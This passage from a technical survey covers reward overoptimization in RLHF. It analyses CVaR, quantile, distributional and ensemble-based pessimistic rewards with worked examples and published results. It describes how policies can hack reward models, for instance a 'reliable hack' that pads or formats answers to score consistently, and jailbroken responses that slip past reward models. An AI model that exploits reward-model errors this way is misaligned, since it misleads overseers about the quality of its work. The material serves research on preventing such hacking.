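Suppose the reference policy gives two responses with equal probability, the responses score 3 and 1, and τ is 1. The best policy gives them with probabilities of 88% and 12%. The penalty subtracts 0.57 from the first score and adds 1.43 to the second, so both become 2.43. The result is the same if the score of 3 is an error, so maximizing CVaR gives an overrated response as much excess probability as maximizing the mean does.

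In experiments the risk level α does matter, because one set of network weights has to serve every prompt and training stops before it reaches the exact optimum. α then determines which responses the updates concentrate on. When Liu and colleagues changed the α given to the 70-million-parameter policy from 0.16 to 0.46, the average of the lowest fifth of its scores fell from 8.55 to 6.12.

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) concentrate on low-scoring text more directly. A policy produces fewer bad responses as it improves, so methods that rely on sampling them from the policy learn slowly. Zhao and colleagues instead train a second language model to generate low-scoring text, and then lower the probability that the policy gives to that text.

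In a small test, the policy wrote two tokens after the words "This man is a", with a toxicity classifier as the reward model. Zhao and colleagues calculated the exact probability that the output contained a word from a separate list, mostly of swear words. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first and then only slightly. The new method reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

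The word list checks the result independently, but the search for bad text still relies on the classifier. The second model is meant to generate each output in proportion to its probability under the policy times e^(−βr), where r is the output's score and β sets how strongly the model favors low scores. With β = 1, a score five points too high makes a bad output about 148 times less likely to be generated.

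### The reliable hack

When the policy's ability is limited, optimizing the lower tail of scores across responses can make hacking worse. Suppose an honest policy answers well 80% of the time and makes a mistake the other 20%, but can't tell which answers are wrong. The reward model correctly scores the good answers 10 and the bad ones 2. Two other policies exploit errors in the reward model. One gets consistent scores and the other gets erratic ones.

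| Policy | Scores | Mean score | CVaR at 0.2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 (80%) or 2 (20%) | 8.4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Reliable hack | always 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Erratic hack | 20 (50%) or 1 (50%) | 10.5 | 1 | 1 |

Maximizing the mean selects the honest policy over the reliable hack, but maximizing CVaR selects the hack and lowers the true reward from 8.4 to 1. This happens even at moderate risk levels. For any α of at least 0.2, the honest policy's CVaR is 10 − 1.6/α, which is below the hack's CVaR of 7 whenever α is below 0.53.

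If the choice is between the honest policy and the erratic hack, CVaR instead selects the honest policy. If all three policies are available, the mean selects the erratic hack and CVaR selects the reliable hack, so switching from the mean to CVaR only replaces one hack with another.

The reliable hack avoids a penalty because its tail contains no low scores. Reweighting its responses, as in the dual form of CVaR, leaves the value at 7. The objective penalizes inconsistent scores, and an exploit can score more consistently than honest work. This is because a policy can add length, apologies or a favored format to nearly every answer but cannot solve every difficult problem. Neither Chaudhary and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured how consistently exploitative responses scored, so their experiments don't show how common reliable hacks are.

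### Predicting a distribution of ratings

A reward model can also predict how much the ratings of one response would vary, usually through quantile regression. Ordinary regression minimizes the squared error, so its best prediction is the mean. To predict the α-quantile, training instead minimizes the absolute error, multiplied by α if the label is above the prediction and by 1 − α if it is below. At α = 0.1, predicting a point too high is penalized nine times as much as predicting a point too low. If 80% of ratings are 9 and 20% are 2, the average loss is 1.12 for predicting the mean of 7.6, 1.26 for predicting 9, and 0.56 for predicting 2, which is the 10% quantile.

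Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, built a reward model of this kind on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Existing datasets supplied ratings for 19 attributes, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and code style. For each attribute, Dorka trained 19 linear regressions, one for each quantile from 5% to 95% in steps of 5. A gating network sets the weight of each attribute based on the prompt. The model's overall 5% quantile is the weighted average of the attributes' 5% quantiles, and the other quantiles are calculated the same way.

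This way of averaging can hide a conflict between attributes. If every rater gives a response 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and the two attributes have equal weight, every overall quantile is 0.5. The model then predicts no variation for a response that is helpful but unsafe. The lower tail of its scores reflects only how much ratings vary within each attribute.

When training a policy, Dorka does not use a low quantile as the reward. The reward is the utility

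E[−exp(−λr)]

averaged over the predicted quantiles, where a larger λ gives low ratings more influence. Suppose a response is equally likely to get a rating of 1 or 9. With λ = 1, it has the same utility as a response that always gets 1.69, and with λ = 0.1, the same as one that always gets 4.22. Unlike a quantile, the utility depends on every rating, but it does so very unevenly. With λ = 1, raising the 9 to 100 changes almost nothing, while lowering the 1 to 0 reduces the equivalent constant rating from 1.69 to 0.69.

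Policy training averages this utility over sampled responses, so it pools variation in ratings with variation from sampling. As a result, it again favors the reliable hack. With λ = 1, the honest policy in the table is worth as much as a constant 3.6, and the hack is worth 7.

Dorka trained one policy with this utility and another with the expected reward. The first policy ended with higher predicted quantiles from 5% to 25% and a similar expected reward. But the same reward model guided the training and produced these measurements, so a policy that had learned to exploit it could have achieved the same result. The quantile model was also tested independently on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. It scored 91.2 out of 100, and a similar model without quantiles scored 90.8. This supports the accuracy of the model's average predictions on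 existing responses, but the test didn't involve its lower tail or a policy trained against it.

Dorka states that the model captures aleatoric uncertainty. Error on unfamiliar responses is a different problem, and it can affect a low quantile as well as the mean. Suppose the training responses have between 100 and 500 words, and both harsh and generous raters give longer ones higher ratings. If L is the length in hundreds of words, a linear model might fit a 5% quantile of 1 + L and a 95% quantile of 3 + L. For a padded answer of 2,000 words, it would predict 21 and 23. The range is as narrow as for a short answer, and the low quantile rises with padding as much as the mean does.

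### When conflicting labels mark the exploit

The best evidence that a predicted tail can expose errors comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, one group of raters was asked to choose the more helpful and honest response, and another to choose the response that better avoided going along with a harmful request. A reward model trained on the combined data does not receive the rater's instruction as input.

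Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, ordinary training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This count measures how often raters prefer a response, but not how much it matters to them. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot serves mostly wealthy students, who slightly prefer reading about other things to reading about a grant for low-income students. Ordinary training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little and harms the students who need it a lot.

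Their alternative gives each response a distribution of scores. Training adjusts the distributions so that a score drawn for the preferred response is likely to exceed one drawn for the other. Comparisons record only which response won, but they contain information about spread. A mediocre response usually beats bad responses and loses to good ones. A response that helps with a harmful request may win about half its comparisons against both bad and good responses, because one group of raters favors it and the other rejects it. A model that predicts a single score might place both the mediocre and the harmful response in the middle. A distributional model can give the mediocre response a narrow distribution and the harmful one a mixture of very high and very low scores, so a low quantile separates them.

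This matters for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request. Many of them work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, so the two groups of raters disagree about the resulting responses. A reward model can learn that disagreement from its labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, counting how often a reward model scored the jailbroken response higher.

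| Reward model | Ranking by the mean | Ranking by a low quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one score | 25.1% | – |
| Predicts a mean and a variance | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| Predicts probabilities for a set of score levels | 32.1% | 13.4% |

Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when they ranked responses by the mean, so the improvement came from using the tail. The experimenters know which response is jailbroken, so they can check the rankings without relying on the reward model. But a reward model could do well on this test by favoring every refusal. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024), which reuses the test, therefore also checks whether a reward model scores the more helpful response higher when the prompt is harmless.

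The result shows that a lower tail can correct some ranking errors, but not what would happen if a policy were trained against it, since the responses were fixed in advance. In the remaining 13.4% of pairs, the jailbroken response scores higher even at the low quantile. A policy under strong optimization could learn to produce more such responses.

The method also needs labels that conflict on flawed responses but not on sound ones. For the jailbroken responses, someone had already collected harmlessness judgments of similar responses. If an answer cites an invented source and neither group of raters checks citations, both groups may like it, and then even its low-quantile score will be high. Raters can also disagree about an answer that has nothing wrong with it. If more than a fraction α of them dislike an honest answer about a divisive subject, its α-quantile is low however much the others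 value it.

### Disagreement among raters and among rewrites

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use disagreement to choose among finished responses, without retraining the policy. For each candidate, they convert its ratings R into

V = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λR)]

and return the candidate with the highest V. This is the utility used by Dorka, converted back into rating points, so ratings of 1 and 9 again give 1.69 at λ = 1. In a variant called DARC-ε, the method takes every candidate whose V is within ε of the best and returns the one with the least disagreement.

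Zou and colleagues tested the method on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, using one group of raters to select candidates and another to evaluate them. The second group gave an average rating of 7.56 to the candidates with the highest mean rating from the first group, 7.84 to those chosen by DARC, and 8.08 to those chosen by DARC-ε. On the worst 10% of prompts, the average was 6.73 when selecting by mean rating and 7.62 with DARC-ε. On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, DARC-ε raised the overall average from 7.62 to 8.34.

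A rule that doesn't maximize the mean can still produce a higher mean, probably because the candidate with the highest average among a few raters owes its position partly to luck. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters. With four raters, a standard deviation of 1 gives a standard error of 0.5, and a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.25. Avoiding disagreement therefore favors candidates whose averages are more reliable. The spread here indicates probable sampling error, which more raters would remove. The selection used human ratings directly, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

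Developers seldom have several human ratings for every candidate. Zou and colleagues instead rewrite each response in slightly different styles without changing its meaning, and measure how much one reward model's scores vary. If the rewrites are equally good, any variation in their scores must be reward-model error. This variation is therefore a more direct sign of error than variation among sampled responses or raters.

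The test can detect only errors that change with style. If a response contains a false claim that the reward model fails to penalize, every rewrite contains it too, and all the scores may be too high. This fits the comparison with human raters, in which the spread of scores across rewrites had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, and 0.41 after Zou and colleagues controlled for score and length. When the spread was low but raters disagreed, they often disagreed about whether the response was valid or complete.

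In an automated test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, DARC-ε reduced the average spread from 6.50 to 5.29 and lowered the average score only from 4.53 to 4.46. The smaller spread was to be expected, because the spread was part of the selection rule as well as the reported measure of risk. In another experiment, the same three reward models were used to select responses and to evaluate them. DARC-ε beat ordinary selection on 296 prompts, tied on 168 and lost on 36. Only the test with separate human raters had an independent scorer.

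### Reducing the weight of uncertain scores

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a quantile reward model but use its median as the reward. They use the distance between a low and a high quantile to measure how far to trust that reward. They set this distance so that the intervals contain at least 90% of the labels in examples held out from training.

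Their experiments support the idea that one model's predicted spread can identify its less accurate scores on familiar data. In each of three datasets, they selected the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, the mean squared error for this half was 0.38, compared with 1.48 for a random half scored by a model without uncertainty estimates. The corresponding figures for another dataset, HelpSteer, were 0.39 and 0.61. The labels stood in for the truth, so part of this error is noise in the labels.

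The 90% guarantee holds only if new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. Optimization breaks this condition by moving the policy toward unusual responses, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals unreliable. They say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments only test predictions on fixed datasets, and they leave the wider evaluation of policy training to future work.

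In the proposed training procedure, the policy samples a group of responses, and each response influences the update by

S / (S + N) · (r − μ) / √S

where μ is the group's mean reward, N is the uncertainty of the response, expressed as a variance, and S is the variance of rewards in the group after subtracting the average N. If N is nine times S, the first factor is 0.1, so the response has a tenth of the influence it would have had with no uncertainty.

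Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good, short answer scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the group's mean is 9. Ordinary standardization gives the padded answer an influence of +1.66 and the good one −0.15. The new weighting can shrink the padded answer's influence toward zero if the reward model is uncertain about that answer. It cannot make the influence negative, as a low quantile might, so the policy still moves toward padding, but more slowly. The mean of 9 also includes the inflated score of 20, so the update still discourages the good answer.

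## How does taking the lower tail across several reward models work, and what does it guarantee?

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can still score a response differently. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on one dataset with identical settings, so the models differed only because of randomness in training. The models still gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman.

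Some of that variation may be harmless, since only the differences between a model's scores matter. But if one model scores every response far higher than another does, the minimum of their two scores always comes from the lower-scoring model. To prevent this, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, first shift and rescale each model's scores using separate data. They warn that a model can still score responses to particular prompts too high after this step. Once the scores share a scale, disagreement about a response means at least one model is wrong about it. The lower tail across models therefore reflects reward-model error, unlike a tail across sampled responses.

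### Rules for combining the scores

An aggregation rule turns the scores of an ensemble of k reward models into one reward. Four rules are common:

- The mean is the sum of the scores divided by k.
- The minimum is the lowest score.
- The variance-penalized mean is the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
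- CVaR at level α is the average of the lowest fraction α of the scores.

Suppose eight of ten models score a response 5 and the other two score it −5. The variance is 16.

| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mean | 3 |
| Variance-penalized mean, λ = 0.1 | 1.4 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 1 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | −5 |
| Minimum | −5 |
| Variance-penalized mean, λ = 1 | −13 |

If a response exploits an error that eight of ten reward models make, the other two can still give it low scores, so the minimum is low even though the mean is high. But if the two low scores are the errors, using the minimum penalizes a good response. Coste and colleagues point out that using the minimum prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward, whereas one model that does can be enough to inflate the mean.

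Unlike the other rules, the variance-penalized mean can lower a response's reward when one model gives it a higher score. With λ = 1, if one of the eight models raises its score from 5 to 6, the mean rises to 3.1 but the variance rises to 16.5, so the reward falls from −13 to −13.4.

### One formula behind several rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single worst-case problem. Let P be the distribution that gives each model's score r a probability of 1/k. An adversary may replace P with any other distribution Q over the same scores, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

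R = min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ P)

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives Q = P · e^(−r/β) / C, where C = E_P[e^(−r/β)]. The logarithm of Q/P is then −r/β − log C, so the divergence term equals −E_Q[r] − β log C. The expected scores cancel, which leaves

R = −β log E_P[exp(−r/β)]

Zou and colleagues apply the same formula to raters' verdicts, with λ in place of 1/β. The dual form of CVaR also describes an adversary, but with a fixed limit instead of a penalty.

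In the ten-model example with β = 5, the adversary raises the combined probability of the two low scores from 20% to 65%. The expected score falls to −1.49, the divergence is 0.474 nats, and R = −1.49 + 5 × 0.474 = 0.88. As β grows, the divergence penalty keeps the probabilities closer to their original values, and R approaches the mean. As β shrinks toward zero, the adversary can move all the probability to the lowest score, and R approaches the minimum.

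The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/β:

R = mean − variance / (2β) + κ₃ / (6β²) − …

where κ₃ is the average cubed distance from the mean. For a normal distribution, all terms after the variance are zero, so the variance-penalized mean with λ = 1/(2β) is exact. The ten scores are far from normal.

| β | Exact R | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.83 | 2.84 |
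| 5 | 0.88 | 1.40 |
| 1 | −3.39 | −5.00 |
| 0.5 | −4.20 | −13.00 |

At β = 5 the approximation is too high, because κ₃ is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. At β = 0.5 it gives −13, which is much too low. The two low scores dominate the exact formula, which gives −0.5 × log(0.2 e^10 + 0.8 e^−10) ≈ −4.2. No reweighting of scores between −5 and 5 can average −13, so the approximation no longer describes a worst case.

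Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, because three to ten scores are too few to show much about the shape of a distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. They suggest CVaR if extreme scores are common.

They also suggest setting β equal to τ, the weight of the KL penalty in policy training, while acknowledging that the two parameters serve different purposes. If τ = 1 and two models score a response 3 and 0, training on each model alone would multiply the response's reference probability by factors proportional to 20 and 1. Training on the mean score would instead use the geometric mean of these factors, 4.5, and training on R would use their harmonic mean, 1.9.

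Pessimism comes from assuming an adversary, not from uncertainty about the reward alone. Hahami and colleagues show that another standard derivation, which treats the policy as the result of Bayesian inference, gives +β log E[exp(r/β)]. This value is never below the mean. For the ten models at β = 0.5 it is 4.9, so disagreement among them raises the reward.

### The tail for one response and for a whole policy

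The rules above give each response a reward that an ordinary training algorithm can maximize on average. A developer can instead average the policy's scores under each model and then take the lower tail of those averages, as Eriksson and Dimitrakakis do. The two methods can give different results even with only two models and three possible responses.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
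| Response A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Response B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Response C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B equally often | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Taking the minimum for each response makes C the best choice, with a reward of 4. Taking the minimum of the two models' average scores for the whole policy makes a mixture of A and B best, because it averages 5 under either model. The average of the per-response minimums cannot exceed the lower of the two models' averages, because each response's minimum is at most its score under either model. The same inequality holds for CVaR.

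The policy-level tail assumes that one model is right about everything. If so, the mixture earns 5 on average, although half of its responses are worthless. But if model 1 is wrong about A and model 2 is wrong about B, the mixture earns nothing. The response-level minimum allows for that combination, so it is more cautious. It also penalizes small, unrelated disagreements that would average out over thousands of prompts.

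### Hedging between reward functions

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply the tail to whole policies. Their agent watches demonstrations and infers which reward functions could explain them. Since many can, it draws a sample from the posterior, which is the probability distribution over reward functions given the demonstrations. It then maximizes

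w · (mean return) + (1 − w) · (CVaR of return)

where each reward function contributes the policy's expected return under it, and w sets the balance. A policy's return is the sum, over states and actions, of how often the policy takes each action multiplied by its reward. Together with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, this turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly if the environment's transition probabilities are known.

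In one experiment by Brown and colleagues, a factory can replace a machine's parts or let them age. Neglect has a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one, and this risk grows as the parts age. Across 2,000 sampled reward functions, the policy optimized for mean return never replaced parts. The policy optimized only for CVaR, over the worst 1% of returns, always replaced them in the oldest state and did so at random in two earlier states. Randomizing hedges between reward functions that make neglect expensive and those that make replacement expensive, much as mixing A and B does.

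In another experiment, an agent had to reach an exit on a grid of white and red cells after seeing one demonstration, which avoided red but left the penalty for entering it unclear. When the agent optimized only CVaR, it took a shortcut through a red cell, because some plausible reward functions also penalized white cells, making a longer route worse. When Brown and colleagues measured each policy's return relative to the demonstrator's, the agent avoided red completely. The demonstrator had never entered a red cell, so entering one now risked doing worse than the demonstrator. The worst case therefore depends on the baseline, and the choice of baseline matters for language models because their reward scores have no natural zero.

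Brown and colleagues evaluated the grid policies on the same posterior they had used to optimize them, and they state that the method doesn't guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous control and tested it against known goals. The algorithm runs the current policy, computes its average return under each sampled reward function, and finds the CVaR threshold. It then weights each reward function in the update by its probability times w, or by its probability times w + (1 − w)/α if the policy's return under it is at or below the threshold. With w = 0.8 and α = 0.05, a reward function at or below the threshold gets six times the weight it would get above it.

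Their clearest result involves a form of reward hacking. A simulated robot had to collect trash from a white area without entering the gray border around it. The training data consisted of three comparisons between demonstrations, and each reward function combined three features: being in the white area, being in the gray area and picking up trash.

| What the policy optimized | Trash collected | Steps in gray area |
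|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Mean of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mean and CVaR combined | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The better demonstrations included more time in the white area, so the best-fitting reward function gave a small reward for being there. Javed and colleagues think the policy trained on it learned merely to stay there. Many other plausible reward functions penalized being in the white area, so a policy that only stayed there scored poorly in the lower tail and had to collect trash to do better.

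This is good evidence that optimizing the lower tail across reward functions can curb hacking, because the amount of trash collected is measured without using any learned reward. The size of the gain is less certain, since Javed and colleagues reported the result for the best of several values of w. The task also favored the method, because it had only three features and the posterior included reward functions under which the exploit scored badly.

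The method gave similar protection in a robot arm task where the demonstrations never entered one region. The sampled reward functions gave that region weights from −1 to +1, with a positive mean. A policy trained on the mean spent an average of 13.5 steps per episode there, compared with 1.7 for the combined objective, although the number of steps varied widely between episodes for both. Using CVaR alone (w = 0) sometimes made training unstable, and in a navigation task it gave a lower mean and a lower CVaR than w = 0.2. Javed and colleagues got similar results when they replaced CVaR with the formula that Hahami and colleagues later used, though they applied it to a policy's average returns rather than to single responses.

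### When pessimism comes with a guarantee

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a general guarantee for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It starts with a problem that arises even when every estimate is right on average. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and has 100 recorded outcomes, while twenty others are worth 0 and have one outcome each. If single outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the twenty estimates averages about 1.9, and an agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate picks a worthless one more than 99% of the time. Subtracting three standard errors from every estimate reduces that rate to under 2%.

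The guarantee requires a penalty Γ that is at least as large as the estimation error for every action. Let L(a) be the estimated reward of action a minus Γ(a). If the agent picks the action a with the highest L, and a* is the best action, then

r(a) ≥ L(a) ≥ L(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

where r is the true reward. The first inequality holds because L is a lower bound on the true reward, the next because the agent chose a over a*, and the last because the estimate for a* is at most Γ(a*) too low before the penalty lowers it by the same amount. The agent therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best action. It loses nothing extra for being ignorant about bad actions. In tasks with several steps, the corresponding penalties along the best policy's path add up.

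The first inequality fails when the reward model is confidently wrong. Suppose a good response has a true reward of 8, a score of 8 and a penalty of 2, so its L is 6. A bad response has a true reward of 0 and a score of 10. If the bad response's penalty is 10 or more, the policy correctly prefers the good response. If the penalty is 1, the bad response's L is 9, so the policy picks it and loses 8 in true reward, twice what the guarantee would have allowed. A single such response can cause this loss if the policy can find it, so the inequality has to hold for every response that optimization might reach.

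More data can make this failure more likely if the reward model has the wrong form. For rewards that are a linear function of known features, Jin and colleagues construct a valid penalty from how well the data cover each combination of features. With 100 times as much data of the same kind, that penalty shrinks to roughly a tenth of its size. But a linear model that has learned from short answers to reward length, as in the earlier example, will overrate a padded answer by the same amount however many short answers it has seen, so the penalty eventually becomes smaller than the error.

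The minimum across an ensemble is a valid lower bound on a response's true reward if at least one member doesn't overrate the response. If each of five models independently has an even chance of overrating a response, all five do so about 3% of the time. In a best-of-n search over 12,500 candidates, all five would overrate about 390. With 18 such models, the chance that they all overrate even one of the 12,500 candidates would fall below 5%.

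In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) divide the comparisons into separate parts and train one policy on each, using a method in which the policy's own probabilities imply a reward. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies gives it, after correcting for differences in scale. They prove that the final policy's loss relative to any other policy depends on how well the data cover that other policy's responses, and the data need not cover every possible response.

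The ensemble must have at least 3.5 · log(X A² / δ) members, where X is the number of prompts, A is the number of possible responses to each, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. That means 43 members for 100 prompts with ten possible responses each and δ = 0.05, but more than 7,500 for 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Barla and colleagues got good results with only two or three members for real language models, but the theorem can't explain why so few were enough. Adding members leaves less training data for each, so the best size is the smallest that secures the lower bound. The proof assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, and therefore that the raters have no bias in common.

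Other guarantees apply to best-of-n. Afrin and Shihab show that if an ensemble's errors have thin tails, the mean score overstates the winner's quality by an amount that grows at most like √(log n). In an idealized linear setting, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) derives a bound that doesn't grow with n for a pessimistic rule that penalizes a response by how much of it lies outside what the reward model has learned. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) bounds the loss of pessimistic best-of-n using a lower confidence limit that becomes accurate as the number of comparisons grows.

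These results depend on a penalty of the right size, and an ensemble's spread can be far too small. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested five predictors that shared 89% of their parameters. Their squared error was 174 times what their spread implied, so a typical error was about 13 times as large as expected. Five separately trained models were twice as well calibrated over 100 steps, but their spread was still far too small.

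### When a penalty improves on the mean

Averaging already removes part of the members' errors, so a penalty on disagreement is useful only if disagreement helps to predict the error that remains. In one standard case it doesn't. Let e_i be member i's error on a response, and suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with the same variance σ² for every member and response. Let ē be the average of the k errors. A member's distance from the mean score is e_i − ē, because the true reward cancels, and

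Cov(ē, e_i − ē) = σ²/k − σ²/k = 0

Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent. The spread depends only on the distances e_i − ē, so it contains no information about ē. In Afrin and Shihab's geometric description, the mean's error lies along the direction in which all members err equally, and disagreement is perpendicular to that direction.

In this case, a penalty on disagreement only adds noise. With five models and σ = 1, the error of the mean score has a variance of 0.2. Subtracting the variance of the scores with λ = 1 raises this to 0.52, and using the minimum score raises it to 0.45. CVaR equals the mean plus a term that depends only on how the scores deviate from the mean, so below level 1 it adds noise too. This is still true under optimization. If 1,000 responses are equally good, the one with the highest mean score is overrated by about 1.4 on average, but its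 scores vary no more across the models than those of the other responses.

Penalizing disagreement can correct the choice of response if the models are less accurate on some responses than on others and disagree more on those. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 around zero and the ensemble's mean score has a normal error with variance v. The best estimate of the true reward is then the mean score divided by 1 + v. A response with a mean score of 3 and v = 2 has an estimated reward of 1.0, while a response with a mean score of 2 and v = 0.1 has one of 1.8. The first response therefore ranks higher by mean score even though its estimated reward is lower. If v is the same for every response, dividing by 1 + v doesn't change the ranking.

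Banerjee and Gopalan prove a similar result for policies, assuming that errors are normal and independent between responses, with variances that can differ. They compare a policy that moves probability less readily where the variance is high with one that ignores the variances, and show that the first is at most as likely as the second to end up worse than the reference. In a simulation with variances between 3 and 100, both policies had an average return of 4.64, but its standard deviation was 0.04 for the variance-aware policy and 0.13 for the other. With variances between 70 and 100, the standard deviations were 0.12 and 0.14. Some of the reduction may come from moving less, because the comparison doesn't let the variance-aware policy move further from the reference than the other.

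In the version they use for language models, the best policy multiplies a response's reference probability by a factor that depends on the score divided by its variance. When the score is negative, higher uncertainty therefore makes a response more likely. For example, a response with a score of −2 and a variance of 4 is multiplied by a larger factor than one with the same score and a variance of 1. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty avoids this problem.

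Disagreement can also be informative when all responses have the same error distribution, provided that distribution isn't normal. Suppose each of five models independently overrates 5% of responses by 10 points and scores the rest correctly. For about 23% of responses, at least one model is wrong, and in nearly all of these cases the models disagree. Whenever they disagree, the mean is at least 2 points too high, while the minimum is correct. The minimum fails only if all five models overrate the same response, which would happen about 3 times in 10 million if their errors were independent. If the models instead underrated 5% of responses by 10 points, the minimum would be 10 points too low wherever they disagreed, and it would reject good responses that the mean rated only slightly too low.

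## Does pessimism across reward models reduce overoptimization in experiments?

In experiments, ensembles of reward models generally reduce overoptimization. Averaging their scores provides much of the benefit. Pessimistic rules, such as taking the minimum score, improve on averaging mainly when many labels are wrong or when the policy is trained with reinforcement learning, and even then not in every study.

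### The first systematic test

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test, using the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues with publicly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and the smaller reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same labels. The members differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order in which they saw the data.

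The experiment compared a single reward model with three ways of combining the scores of several: the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalized mean. It used two optimization methods, best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt (8.4 nats of KL divergence) and 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small updates.

In best-of-n with correct labels, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. Coste and colleagues found it hard to observe overoptimization in this setting, so the gain probably came more from better selection than from preventing a decline. When they flipped 25% of the labels, the gain rose to about 75% and the rules began to differ. The gold score peaked and then fell under the mean, but it did not fall within 12,500 samples under the minimum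 or the variance penalty.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 per nat prevented it with no noticeable loss in the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final score was clearly lower. The results were similar with 35% of the labels flipped, and the gold score remained stable when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps.

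In the printed samples, a policy trained with PPO on one reward model correctly named the closest airport to Seattle, then repeated in slightly different words that it was a major hub. The two policies trained with the pessimistic rules repeated themselves less, but one put the airport 43 miles from the city and the other put it 70 miles to the east. It is about 14 miles south of downtown. A few samples can't show how common such errors were, but they show that a policy can stop one kind of exploit and still give false answers.

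### How much comes from averaging

Averaging reward models can remove an exploit, even without a penalty for disagreement, if the models overrate different things. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using a small grid world with two rooms where the true reward came from staying in the inner room. The training data covered the outer room poorly, and single reward models mistakenly gave some places there very high scores. When they froze a learned reward and trained new policies on it from scratch, the results varied widely, and many of the policies earned almost no true reward. With the mean of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the one trained alongside the reward.

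Averaging five reward models shrinks one model's error to a fifth of its size. The error may then be smaller than the reward for staying in the right room, so the policy no longer gains by exploiting it.

Coste and colleagues report win rates that can be used to separate this effect from the effect of pessimism. The win rate is the share of prompts for which the gold model scored the ensemble's response above the response obtained with a single reward model. A win rate of 50% means the ensemble brought no improvement. Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in the gold score, which depend on where the scale has its zero. All the figures below come from runs with 25% of the labels flipped.

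| Optimizer | Size of each reward model | Mean | Variance-penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging alone produced between two thirds and 95% of the improvement over a single model. With the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, averaging added 22.3 percentage points and the penalty added only another 1.5. In PPO, averaging produced less than a tenth of the improvement with the smallest reward models and about half with the largest. The PPO figures are less certain because the win rates varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model was used for comparison.

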